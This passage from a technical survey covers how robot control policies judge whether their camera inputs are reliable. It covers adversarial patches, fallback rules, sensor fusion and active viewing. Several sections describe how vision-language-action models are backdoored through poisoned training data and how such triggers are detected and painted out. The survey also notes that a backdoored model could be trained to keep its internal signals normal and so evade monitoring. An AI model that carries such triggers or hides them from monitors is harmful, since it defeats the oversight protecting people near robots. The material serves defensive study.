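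The uncertainty about the two mugs is aleatoric. More training wouldn't remove it, because both choices are right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so it is closer to what a reliability estimator needs, but it doesn't always indicate unreliable input. An accurate image of an unfamiliar kitchen may be new to the policy and still cause no trouble. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, note that unusual input doesn't by itself reliably predict failure in modern general-purpose policies. A patch might also push the hidden states towards values that are familiar from training.

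### Dirichlet evidence and hidden triggers

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for the hidden triggers of backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a VLA before its owner obtains it. The paper tests two published attacks. BadVLA plants the trigger by training the model further on poisoned data. INFUSE plants it in parts of the network that later training hardly changes, so it survives when the owner trains the model again on clean data. The owner can read the model's hidden states and attention weights and can record some clean runs, but has no examples of the trigger.

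To choose each part of an action, OpenVLA's output layer turns the last hidden state into a score *z*ₖ for each of the *V* entries in its vocabulary, as a language model does to choose a word. Fu and colleagues apply that output layer to the hidden state of every token at every layer, and compute

*e*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ), *α*ₖ = *e*ₖ + 1, *S* = Σₖ *α*ₖ,

EU = *V* / (*S* + *V*).

Here *e*ₖ counts as evidence for entry *k*, and EU is the epistemic uncertainty, which falls as evidence accumulates. The *α*ₖ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution in MATE from two outcomes to many. With a vocabulary of three entries, the formula gives:

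| Evidence *e* | Probabilities | *S* | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 20, 1, 1 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 25 | 0.11 |
| 20, 20, 20 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 63 | 0.05 |

The top and bottom rows give the same probabilities, but the uncertainty in the bottom row is about a seventh of that in the top row. EU depends on the total amount of evidence, not on how evenly it is divided, so an ambiguous scene need not raise it. However, adding a constant to every *z*ₖ changes EU without changing the probabilities, so ordinary training doesn't push the total toward a meaningful level. Fu and colleagues therefore don't treat EU as a calibrated probability and only compare it with the same model's values on clean runs.

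Uncertainty varies across the image in clean runs, but it became nearly uniform in the later layers when either attack was triggered. The team attributes this to the trigger boosting the evidence everywhere. For example, two tokens with total evidence of 3 and 22, as in the first two rows of the table, differ in uncertainty by 0.23. If a trigger multiplies both totals by 10, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.01, and the difference shrinks to 0.07.

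The anomaly score adds up five statistics, each measured relative to its normal value on clean runs. Two are the average and the lowest uncertainty anywhere in the network, and low values are suspicious. Two measure total evidence, at its highest and on average in the late layers, and high values are suspicious. The fifth is the spread of uncertainty over the image in the first layer, and a wide spread is suspicious. None of the five directly measures the late uniformity that motivated the design. Four depend only on the amount of evidence, so the score mainly detects excess evidence.

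The alarm threshold is a high percentile of the scores on clean runs, plus a margin. In a test on recorded features, the score gave false alarms on 17% of clean cases when calibrated with 5 clean samples, and on 2.5% when calibrated with 40. A generic detector that measures distance from the clean average had false-alarm rates of 37% and 3%. Both methods caught every triggered case at both calibration sizes. With enough clean data, the exact way of combining the statistics probably matters little.

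### Finding the trigger and painting over it

To find the cause of an alarm, the defence shortlists eight image tokens that receive much more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole. It forms compact regions around them, each covering at most 16 tokens (about 6% of the image), then hides each region in turn and recomputes the score. It accepts only regions that, when hidden, bring the score down to the threshold or below, and among those it favours small regions that lower the score a lot. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the image scores 9. If hiding the bowl lowers the score to 8.5 and hiding a small purple block lowers it to 2, the defence would choose the block.

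The defence then inpaints the chosen region, filling it in to match its surroundings, and gives the repaired image to the policy. If no region qualifies, the robot switches to its fallback.

Hiding regions to test them improves the defence. With BadVLA's trigger in view, OpenVLA completed 88.4% of tasks under the full method, compared with 74.0% when the region was chosen by attention alone. The last refinement, which merges neighbouring regions with similar effects, raised success on the Long tasks from 57.0% to 83.5% but lowered it on Goal from 86.5% to 74.0%.

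The main evaluation used 500 runs per cell. Without a defence, the trigger made every run fail, and the success rate without it was between 92.6% and 98.6%. The table gives OpenVLA's success rates with the defence.

| Suite | BadVLA, no trigger (%) | BadVLA, trigger (%) | INFUSE, no trigger (%) | INFUSE, trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.2 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Object | 99.0 | 90.6 | 98.0 | 97.4 |
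| Goal | 97.8 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 93.4 |
| Long | 92.8 | 84.0 | 92.4 | 86.6 |

The defence lowered task success on clean runs by at most 1.2 points. Fu and colleagues define attack success as the share of trigger-free success lost when the trigger is present. The defence cut this from 100% to an average of 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE. It raised an alarm in 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA runs and all 2,000 INFUSE runs, with no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. Most remaining failures occur because the defence chooses the wrong region. When the team supplied BadVLA's true trigger position, average task success rose from 90.2% to 96.1%.

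The baselines did far worse. JPEG compression and added random noise both left the two attacks at 100%, although JPEG compression had worked well against optimised noise in Chang and colleagues' tests. A trigger is a visible object or pattern, and neither method removes it. Resetting the 20% of modules whose weights had moved furthest from the original model left BadVLA at 99.9% and INFUSE at 60.1%. However, none of these baselines tries to locate a trigger. Fu and colleagues describe Februus, an earlier defence that erases and inpaints suspicious regions for image classifiers, as close in spirit to theirs, but they don't report it as a baseline.

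Results on π0.5, a successor to π0, were more uneven. With BadVLA's trigger present, the defended model completed 90.8% of Spatial tasks but only 60.6% of Long tasks. Tests on a physical arm used two tasks, putting strawberries in a bowl and stacking blocks, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. With the trigger present, the defence raised successes from 1 in 30 on each task to 15 in 30 for the strawberries and 24 in 30 for the blocks. Without the trigger, the poisoned model succeeded 17 and 28 times in 30, so the defence restored most of its normal performance.

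Monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each policy call on clean runs, on top of roughly 105 to 115 milliseconds for the policy itself. On triggered runs the average addition rose to between 16 and 50 milliseconds, but most calls took less than this average suggests, because the defence searched for a region in only 3% to 8% of them, presumably because it keeps repairing a region once it has found it. If monitoring takes the same time on both kinds of run, each search must take about 340 to 420 milliseconds, or three to four times as long as the policy itself.

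Fu and colleagues limit their claim to triggers that occupy a small, removable part of the image. A colour filter covers the whole image, so there is no small region to remove, and if the trigger is the bowl the robot has to pick up, painting it out ruins the task. In these cases they want the robot to stop. They also exclude triggers outside the camera image, severe changes in the surroundings and attackers who adapt to the defence.

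### Attention entropy

The entropy of the policy's attention weights, which add up to 1, is a signal that takes less computation. As *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (2026) explains, this entropy is highest when attention is uniform and zero when all of it falls on one token. With four tokens, uniform attention gives 2 bits, and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.24 bits. The result is the same whichever token has the 0.97, so a policy fixed on the right mug can have the same attention entropy as one fixed on an adversarial patch.

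*DeCoDrift* (2026), a study of models that outline objects in images, warns that neither low nor high attention entropy is always a good sign. Concentrated attention (low entropy) may mean that the model has found the object or that it is stuck on a distractor, and diffuse attention (high entropy) may be a legitimate use of context.

The signal also varies for reasons unrelated to the input's reliability. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found that it rises with an action's position in a VLA's action chunk, then levels off. A single threshold would therefore flag later actions more often than earlier ones, even on clean images. It is also unclear which layer to monitor, since INFUSE's trigger draws attention earlier in the network than BadVLA's.

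Hidden states may be more informative about failure than attention. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared summaries of π0.5's attention with probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's hidden states. The strongest predictor of failure on LIBERO was the confidence of a probe for the direction of the robot's movement.

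### Disagreement among velocity fields

π0 and many newer policies generate actions by flow matching. The policy starts with a chunk *x* of random numbers and moves it towards a usable action in small steps:

*x* ← *x* + *v*(*x*, *s*, *o*) δ.

Here *o* is the observation, *s* runs from 0 to 1 in steps of δ, and *v* is the velocity (direction and speed) that the network has learned to predict. Different random starts can lead to different actions. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) generates several chunks from the same observation and measures the spread of the planned hand movements. If the spread is too wide, the robot examines part of the image more closely. But the spread would also be wide if the robot could reach for either of two identical mugs, even if the image were reliable.

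Römer and colleagues get round this by comparing several models trained on the same data. They follow the path that model *i* takes from a random start, and at each of its *N* steps they compute the velocity that model *j* would have chosen at the same point. The disagreement for this pair is

(1/*N*) Σₛ [*s*/(1 − *s*)] ‖*v*ᵢ(*x*ₛ, *s*, *o*) − *v*ⱼ(*x*ₛ, *s*, *o*)‖²,

and the final score averages this over all pairs and several random starts. If both models would choose either mug with equal probability and their velocities match, the score is zero, however much the sampled actions vary.

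The weight *s*/(1 − *s*) comes from a theorem that expresses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' action distributions as a weighted sum of their velocity differences. Averaged over pairs of models, this divergence is an approximate upper bound on epistemic uncertainty, which is the average divergence of each model's distribution from that of the whole group. Late steps, when little of the random start remains, count most. With four steps at *s* = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the weights are 0, 1/3, 1 and 3. If two models' velocities differ by 0.2 at every step, the score is 0.2² × 4.33 / 4, or about 0.043, and doubling the difference would quadruple the score.

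Römer and colleagues report that this score was 8 percentage points more accurate overall at detecting failures than existing methods. They also used it to decide which tasks needed more human demonstrations. Across three real tasks, this raised average success from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations.

The disagreement score was designed for unfamiliar situations, not for attackers. Models trained on the same data may share weaknesses, so a patch that transfers between them could mislead them all in the same direction and leave the disagreement low. Training every model on the same poisoned data would be worse, since they would all learn to respond to the trigger.

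Several methods use a single model and need less computation. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) measures how strongly nearby paths converge, since strong convergence indicates low uncertainty. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) measures how much a single path curves. Paths are nearly straight when the right action is clear but curve in both ambiguous and unfamiliar scenes, so curvature doesn't show which problem the robot has. *LM-X* (2026) trains the policy to predict the size of its own error, but states that this neither isolates epistemic uncertainty nor certifies safety in unfamiliar conditions.

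### Consistency of stated reasoning

Some policies write a short explanation before they act, which gives an estimator text to check. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that writes a sentence or two and plans 64 waypoints over the next 6.4 seconds. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, once with clean images and once with each of eight disturbances: four levels of random noise, two levels of fog, and images made too dark or too bright. They fixed the random seed, so any difference in the output came from the image.

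The planned route moved by 4.1 m on average when the explanation stayed the same and by 21.8 m when even one word changed. Treating a changed explanation as an alarm caught 65% of the routes that moved by more than 5 m and gave false alarms on 10% of the others. The alarm worked best under the mildest noise, catching 79% with 4% false alarms. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63% with 27% false alarms, apparently because the model kept writing plausible sentences that no longer depended much on the image.

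Priyadershi and Frtunikj's formula for route deviation combines the differences at all 64 waypoints, so a deviation of 5 m, which they describe as enough to cross several lanes, could mean about 0.6 m at each waypoint. A changed route also isn't necessarily a worse one. Even the heaviest noise increased the average distance from the route actually driven only from 2.00 m to 2.30 m. In dark images, 39% of explanations changed, but that distance grew by only 0.05 m.

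The bigger obstacle is that the alarm needs a clean image of the same moment, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from consecutive frames or training a classifier to replace the clean reference, but they haven't tested either. The wording of a single explanation doesn't show whether the image is damaged, because the model used equally confident phrases, such as "since the lane ahead is clear", on damaged images.

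In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested a check that needs no clean copy. They used three VLAs on LIBERO: OpenVLA-OFT, which has no reasoning step; DeepThinkVLA, which writes a plan; and RD-VLA, which refines its hidden states in a loop. The table gives the models' success rates. The optimised noise changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | DeepThinkVLA (%) | RD-VLA (%) |
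|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Random image noise | 89.0 | 92.7 | 14.8 |
| Optimised image noise | 18.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |

Models with a reasoning step can thus be much more or much less robust. The study tested only one model of each kind, so it can't show that the reasoning is responsible, and switching off DeepThinkVLA's written plan made no detectable difference under random noise. RD-VLA amplified disturbances almost equally with 8 and 12 passes through its loop, so its weakness doesn't build up with each pass.

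The check scores whether DeepThinkVLA's plan agrees with the instruction, mainly on which object to handle. Its AUROC was 0.996 when Trinh and colleagues swapped the object named in the plan, but only 0.46 to 0.69 when they disturbed the image. They explain that a disturbed image affects the plan and the action through the same internal representation, so the two shift together. A plan can also name the right object while the arm reaches for the wrong place.

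They then stopped the robot whenever the check raised an alarm, with the threshold set for about 8% false alarms on clean runs. The check stopped 4.2% of runs under optimised noise, barely more than the 3.7% it stopped on clean runs. Adding a second signal for unusual actions, with equal weight, raised the stop rate under noise to 27.7%. The team stresses that no combination raised task success, which is expected because a monitor that can only stop the robot cannot make a failing run succeed. By their figures, the combined monitor stopped about 40% of the runs that would have failed, but lowered task success by about 8 percentage points. That could be worthwhile if a failed run means a broken glass, but not if it only means a dropped sponge.

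The two studies are compatible. DeepThinkVLA's plans changed when the team altered the image, and larger changes in the text tended to accompany larger changes in the action (a correlation of 0.44). Priyadershi and Frtunikj could detect such changes because they had the clean explanation for comparison. Without it, a consistent explanation looks much the same whether the scene it describes is true or false.

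### How separate these estimators are

All these designs separate the decision rule from the policy, but the rule still relies on hidden states, attention weights or written plans produced by the network under attack. In *r* = g(*x*, *c*), the extra evidence *c* is at most a record of how the policy behaves on clean runs, which contains no information about the scene in front of the robot.

This matters more for a backdoor than for a patch. An attacker who prints a patch controls part of the image but not the network that produces the readings, whereas one who plants a backdoor also chose the weights and could in principle train the model to keep its readings normal when the trigger appears. Fu and colleagues hide a region and measure the effect, which is a stronger test than reading a score, but the measurement still comes from the same network.

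Internal signals are most useful when an attack makes them abnormal, as Deep kNN's results on π0 suggest. A robot that also has joint readings would do well to use those to judge the reliability of inputs about its own body, and internal signals to judge all other inputs.

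## How a reliability score changes what the agent does

A reliability score has no effect until some rule connects it to the agent's behaviour. Even if an estimator separates attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly, the robot can still crash if the rule discards the wrong information or triggers a dangerous fallback. Six kinds of rule cover most designs, and a defence may combine several.

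| Rule | What reaches the policy | What the policy loses | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one source | The chosen source | Anything true in the other source | A wrong choice gives the attacker full control |
| Fall back at a threshold | A yes or no | How doubtful the input is, and which part of it | Needless stops, or a dangerous fallback |
| Mask part of the input | The rest of the image | Everything in the masked region | The mask misses the patch or hides the target object |
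| Weight the sensors | One blended estimate | The disagreement between the sensors | A false sensor reports high confidence |
| Pass a probability to a planner | A number from 0 to 1 | Which part is doubtful | The number is miscalibrated |
| Gather more evidence | Further images or readings | Time | The attack works from every viewpoint |

Chang and colleagues' judge chooses either the sign or the user. This is sensible when a compromise would be worse than either option. For example, a car that averaged "turn right" and "drive ahead" would leave the road.

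Masking, as in Wang, Xu and Li's defence, lets the robot continue its task, but only if the mask is in the right place. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested PatchZero on a face recogniser. PatchZero, which locates a suspected patch and removes it, cut the success rate of one standard impersonation attack from 100% to 4%. When the attacker took the defence into account, the rate was 90%. Training the patch-finder on adversarial patches instead of random noise lowered that rate only to 61%.

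### When to fall back

Let *p* be the probability that an input is bad, *H* the cost of relying on a bad input, and *F* the cost of the fallback. Relying on a good input costs nothing. The expected cost of relying on the input is *pH*, and the fallback costs *F* whether the input was good or bad. The robot should therefore fall back when *pH* > *F*, or

*p* > *F*/*H*.

If a collision is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is a 1/50, or 2%, chance of collision. At that threshold, relying on the input 100 times would cause two collisions on average, which is as bad as stopping all 100 times.

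This restates the earlier rule for wiping tables and pouring water, except that *F* is now the loss from using the fallback, which the agent incurs whether the input was good or bad.

With a threshold as low as 2%, small errors in the score matter. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents*, corrected an overconfident model by temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1. Their best value of *T* was 1.45. In a choice between two answers, this would lower a confidence of 99% to 96%, raising the estimated chance of error from 1% to 4%. A robot with a 2% threshold would then fall back instead of carrying on.

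If the true figure is 4% and the estimator reports 1%, the robot relies on the input and incurs an average loss of 2, when the fallback would have meant a loss of 1. If the true figure is 1% and the estimator reports 4%, the robot uses the fallback and incurs a loss of 1, when relying on the input would have meant an average loss of 0.5.

As with wiping and pouring, the right threshold depends on what the robot is doing, and the loss from the fallback can change it as much as the loss from an error. Suppose a delivery robot is waiting at a kerb. Staying there has a loss of 1, and driving into traffic because of a false image has a loss of 50, so the threshold is 2%. Halfway across the road, stopping might have a loss of 20, which raises the threshold to 40%. If the estimator reports a 10% chance that the image is bad, the robot should stay at the kerb, but keep moving if it is already in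 the road. An estimator with a fixed 2% threshold would stop it in the road, for a loss of 20 instead of an expected 5, while a fixed 40% threshold would send it off the kerb, for an expected loss of 5 instead of 1.

### Weighting two sensors

A robot with two measurements of the same thing can blend them instead of rejecting one. Let the readings be *x*₁ and *x*₂, with independent errors of variance σ₁² and σ₂². A blend *wx*₁ + (1 − *w*)*x*₂ has variance

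*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂².

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight,

*w* = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Each sensor's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance. Suppose a car's radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead as 20 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and its camera measures it as 22 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m. The inverse variances are 1 and 0.25, so the radar gets 80% of the weight. The blended distance is 20.4 m, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 m, lower than either sensor's alone.

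Now suppose an attacker makes the camera system report 30 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Its inverse variance is 25, so it gets 96% of the weight, and the blended distance becomes 29.6 m. If the radar is right, that is nearly 10 m too far. The blended estimate also has a stated uncertainty of only 0.2 m, because the formula for the variance doesn't depend on how far apart the readings are. Most of the error comes from the camera's false confidence, since the same false reading with its normal standard deviation of 2 m would have moved the estimate only to 22 m.

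A residual test would catch this attack, since *z* is 10²/(1² + 0.2²), or about 96. A more careful attacker could report 22 m, again with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Then *z* is 3.8, below the threshold of 6.63 that allows 1% false alarms, and the estimate moves to 21.9 m. An engineer can limit the effect by rejecting any variance smaller than the sensor achieved in testing.

A source's weight can also be based on its track record. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) blends two estimates of how good each action is, one learned by trial and error and the other computed by planning ahead, with weights that depend on the prediction errors of each. If sensors were weighted this way, a sensor could not gain weight just by reporting high precision, but a false signal that changed smoothly and predictably could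 still get a high weight.

### Letting a planner use the probability

A planner that receives *p* can choose the available action with the lowest expected loss, so it isn't limited to relying on the input or falling back. However, a single probability per image doesn't show whether errors in successive images are correlated. Suppose each of 20 images has an estimated 10% chance of being bad. The chance that all 20 are bad is negligible if the errors are independent, but may be close to 10% if the images all show the same sticker. A planner that assumes independence would become far too confident after a second of video.

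Guo and colleagues' October 2026 study shows how a planner can use such a probability. Their system recognises what a warehouse worker is doing from three motion sensors worn on the left, the right and the trunk. For each two-second window of readings, it can accept the model's answer, request fresh data from one sensor, or hand the decision to a higher-level controller. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a request 0.10 and a handoff 0.30.

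Let *r* be the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, and *b* the estimated reduction in that chance if one sensor is restored. Accepting has an expected cost of *r*, requesting costs (*r* − *b*) + 0.10, and handing off costs 0.30. These invented cases show how the choice changes:

| *r* | *b* | Accept | Request | Hand off | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | Accept |
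| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Request |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Hand off |

If the agent couldn't make a request, this would be the *F*/*H* rule with a threshold of 30%. The last two cases have the same risk but different best actions, so the planner needs both a risk score and an estimate of what another reading would add.

Guo and colleagues simulated seven faults, including missing sensors, noise, lost data and delay, and tested the system on two people whose data they hadn't used in development. Unsafe acceptance is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The penalties for always accepting and always handing off follow directly from the assigned penalty values.

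| Policy | Unsafe acceptance (%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 33.0 | 0.330 |
| Always hand off | – | 0.300 |
| Same mix of actions, assigned at random | 32.9 | 0.319 |
| Sensor quality only | 26.6 | 0.295 |
| Model confidence only | 14.7 | 0.250 |
| Full policy | 13.8 | 0.240 |
| Best choice with hindsight | – | 0.074 |

The full policy cut unsafe acceptance by more than half, but it handed off 57% of windows and accepted only 34%. Handoffs account for about 72% of its average cost. The policy's advantage over using the model's confidence alone is small.

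Requesting fresh data barely reduced the average penalty per window. When the team raised the penalty for a request to 0.20 or more, the policy stopped making requests, yet the average penalty per window never exceeded 0.242. At the original request penalty, the ability to request data therefore lowered that average by at most about 0.002. One reason is that restoring a single sensor could have corrected a wrong answer in only 12.5% of the degraded windows.

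The policy's top choice of sensor to restore would have corrected 85% of the windows where restoring one could help. But the experimenters supplied the quality scores, with 0 for a missing sensor and 1 for a clean one. A real robot would have to estimate them, and an attacker would try to keep them high. After a request, the system also releases the answer without checking it again.

The policy also has a serious weakness that the overall average doesn't show. When a worker was standing still, every answer the policy accepted was wrong. It limited these errors by requesting data or handing off in 84% of the windows in which the worker was standing still.

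In a smaller test on a wind-turbine blade, unsafe acceptance fell from 20.1% to 8.0%, and the policy handed off only 7% of windows. All the data came from a single lightning event. Neither test involved a robot or an attacker, so the study is better evidence for the method of comparing the consequences of each action than for any particular error rate on a robot.

### Looking again

A robot that can move its camera doesn't have to wait for another sensor. Embodied Active Defense (EAD), which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, uses movement to counter adversarial patches. It has a perception model *f* and a movement model π, and repeats this loop:

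1. The perception model combines the current image *o*ₜ with its memory of earlier images, *b*ₜ₋₁. It produces an answer *y*ₜ, such as a person's identity, and an updated memory *b*ₜ.
2. The movement model uses *b*ₜ to choose a camera rotation *a*ₜ.
3. The camera turns and takes the next image.

In symbols,

(*y*ₜ, *b*ₜ) = *f*(*o*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁), *a*ₜ ~ π(*b*ₜ).

Wu and colleagues show that, for one type of training and with unlimited data, the best movement model is greedy, meaning that at each step it picks the view that most reduces the entropy of the answer. Suppose two identities are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a view from the left is expected to make one identity 90% likely, it should reduce the entropy to 0.47 bits. If a view from above is expected to make one only 60% likely, it should reduce the entropy to 0.97 bits, so the camera should move left.

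Low entropy can also mean that the model is confidently wrong. Training partly guards against this, because it compares each answer with the true one and so doesn't reward confidence alone. Once the robot is in use, there is no true answer to compare with. EAD also has no explicit reliability score and raises no alarm. It represents uncertainty about the image only in the memory that its two models share.

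Training the movement model required computing how a slightly different camera angle would have changed the next answer. A simulator of 3D faces made this calculation possible, and pasted-on patches of random noise took the place of real attacks.

The main test used adversarial patches covering 8% of the image, and EAD took up to four steps. The hardest of the standard attacks, 3DAdv, optimises a patch to work from viewpoints up to 15 degrees either side. 3DAdv let an attacker impersonate someone else in 89% of cases without a defence and in 7% with EAD. When the attacker only wanted to avoid recognition, EAD reduced the success rate from 98% to 14%. Accuracy without an attack rose from 88.9% to 90.5%, presumably because extra views also help with faces without patches.

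Wu and colleagues also designed a patch to work against many possible camera movements. With the defence, it succeeded in 8% of impersonation attempts and 22% of attempts to avoid recognition, compared with 100% for both without a defence.

The team removed some parts of EAD to find out which mattered. The table gives impersonation success rates under 3DAdv and under MIM, a general-purpose attack.

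| System | MIM (%) | 3DAdv (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser, several random views | 4 | 77 |
| EAD's perception model, random movement | 18 | 31 |
| With learned movement | 3 | 11 |
| With noise patches in training as well (full EAD) | 4 | 7 |

Almost any change of view defeats the MIM patch, so a robot wouldn't need a learned movement model to deal with it. Random movement works poorly against a patch built to survive changes of viewpoint, and against that kind of patch both the memory and the choice of view make a large difference.

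EAD's results were weaker in driving scenes with patches on billboards. Attacks cut a detector's average precision from 46.6% to between 31% and 34%, and EAD raised it to about 39%, recovering roughly half the loss.

### Planning several looks ahead

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method because the greedy version often returned to views it had already tried. The new version, REIN-EAD, plans over as many as 16 steps. It learns by trial and error, so it no longer needs a simulator that can calculate the effect of a small camera movement. The reward at each step is approximately the drop in the perception model's error since the previous step. Training also uses adversarial patches computed in advance instead of random noise.

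On faces, the defence improves on EAD mostly against attackers who know how it works. The strongest of several attacks designed to defeat it avoided recognition in 14% of cases, down from 22% with EAD. Results under 3DAdv barely changed, and accuracy without an attack fell from 90.5% to 89.0%. On scanned 3D objects, attacks that ignored the defence succeeded at most about 4% of the time, but one designed to defeat it succeeded 29% of the time. The same kind of attack succeeded 45% of the time against the best competing defence.

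In a driving simulator with patches on the vehicles, REIN-EAD kept average precision at 82% to 83% under four attacks, compared with 28% to 39% without a defence.

In the face tests, the team limited the camera's angles so that the agent couldn't succeed just by turning until the patch was out of sight. This makes the experiment more demanding, but a real robot should turn away from the patch if it can. In the object tests, the camera could move up to 90 degrees to either side, where a patch on the front may hardly be visible, so some of the success there may come from avoiding the patch.

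In both studies, the agent also does nothing except look. A robot arm carrying a full cup can't swing its wrist camera freely, and the experiments don't account for the time or risk of moving. As in the earlier mug example, another view is worthwhile only if the expected improvement outweighs that time and risk.

### Why movement ties the two parts together

When the agent moves to get a better view, the extra evidence *c* in *r* = g(*x*, *c*) depends on what the agent just did. An engineer can't fully test the estimator on a fixed set of photographs, because a different movement model would give it different photographs. The engineer also can't judge the movement model alone, because a view is useful only if the perception model can extract information from it.

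Wu and colleagues train the two models together but keep the image feature extractor fixed. Yang and colleagues train the perception model alone first, then both models together. This is a reasonable compromise, because the theory of belief states allows separate components, but the movement component has to account for how the perception component's uncertainty would change with each view. Replacing either model without retraining the other would probably lose much of the benefit.

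### When stopping isn't safe

A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Even landing can be dangerous if there is a road below. The *F*/*H* rule can account for this by penalising such fallbacks heavily, but the robot may then have only bad options left, and it would have done better to avoid that position.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, address this with model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and then plans again from the new position. Sinha and colleagues' version makes two plans at every step:

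- The normal plan pursues the task, using the vision system's estimate of where the robot is.
- The fallback plan uses only the sensors that still work if vision fails. It must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely without vision.

The two plans must begin with the same action. If the estimator raises an alarm after that action, the robot can continue with the rest of the stored fallback plan. If there is no alarm, the controller makes a new pair of plans. The fallback plan has to work for every disturbance, such as wind, and every position error within stated limits. A wider limit on position errors makes normal operation more cautious, while a narrower one triggers the fallback more often.

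In one simulation, a drone has to cross a road. Its recovery set is the ground on either side, where it can land and stay put. The drone first slows down and stays where it can still land on the near side. It crosses only once it has found a plan that would take it to the far side without vision. A comparison drone starts looking for a fallback only after vision has failed, and it crash-lands on the road.

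Landing isn't always the right fallback either. When another simulated drone loses vision while trying to land, the safe response is to climb away. Its recovery set therefore requires enough height to do so, and the controller keeps the drone able to climb away during the descent. The drone hits the ground if its controller is designed on the assumption that vision always works.

The delivery robot halfway across the road had a fallback cost of 20 because its earlier plan had not kept a safe stop within reach. Sinha and colleagues' method keeps that cost low by changing what the robot does before any alarm. This makes the robot somewhat slower in normal operation, as when the drone slows down before the road.

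They also tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, where braking to a stop is a safe fallback. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The reliability estimator was a second network that tries to reproduce each camera image and is expected to do badly on unfamiliar ones. The team used 100 runs to set the alarm threshold and another 900 to test it. With the risk limit set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where the fallback took over, the aircraft would have failed without it.

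The method assumes that the remaining sensors are accurate at all times. A drone that relies on its speed and orientation sensors after losing vision would have no protection if an attacker spoofed those too. The method also can't return the drone to normal operation after an alarm, so one false alarm ends the task, and an attacker could trigger one.

Using Sinha and colleagues' controller with a VLA would take further work. They note that it could make small corrections to another controller's actions instead of planning the task itself, which would suit a VLA. But someone would still have to supply a model of how the robot moves and define a recovery set. Holding still may be enough for an arm above an empty table. But if the arm is halfway through pouring boiling water, the recovery set would have to require the kettle to be upright, and the fallback plan would have to reach that state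 without the camera.

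## The cost in false alarms and delay

A needless fallback wastes time or creates a new danger, and every check also takes time. Single-frame scores capture neither problem, because a task contains many frames and the scene keeps changing while the estimator runs.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose one frame in 1,000 is bad, and an estimator flags 99% of bad frames and 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 frames, it flags 99 of the 100 bad frames and 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so only 9% of its 1,098 alarms are correct. Catching every bad frame would hardly change this figure, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

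Researchers often test on equal numbers of clean and attacked frames, as Wang, Xu and Li did. In such a test, the same estimator's alarms would be right 99% of the time. The AUROC would be the same in both settings because it doesn't depend on how common bad frames are.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time may still justify a fallback, as it would when the delivery robot is at the kerb, but not when it is halfway across the road. A person who has to check every alarm will find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven, and may stop checking carefully.

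### How false alarms accumulate

Now suppose the estimator checks the camera once a second during a one-minute task, and the robot falls back at the first alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 45%.

To keep this below 5%, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be below about 0.09%. Some evaluations apply the same strict rule. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), for example, includes a monitor based on a vision-language model that marks a whole run as failed if it flags even one moment.

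Requiring two alarms in a row cuts the chance of a false fallback to about 59 × 0.01², or 0.6%. But the robot then responds at least one check later, and often much later if the estimator misses some bad frames. An estimator that catches 60% of bad frames needs 1.7 checks on average to raise one alarm, but 4.4 to raise two in a row.

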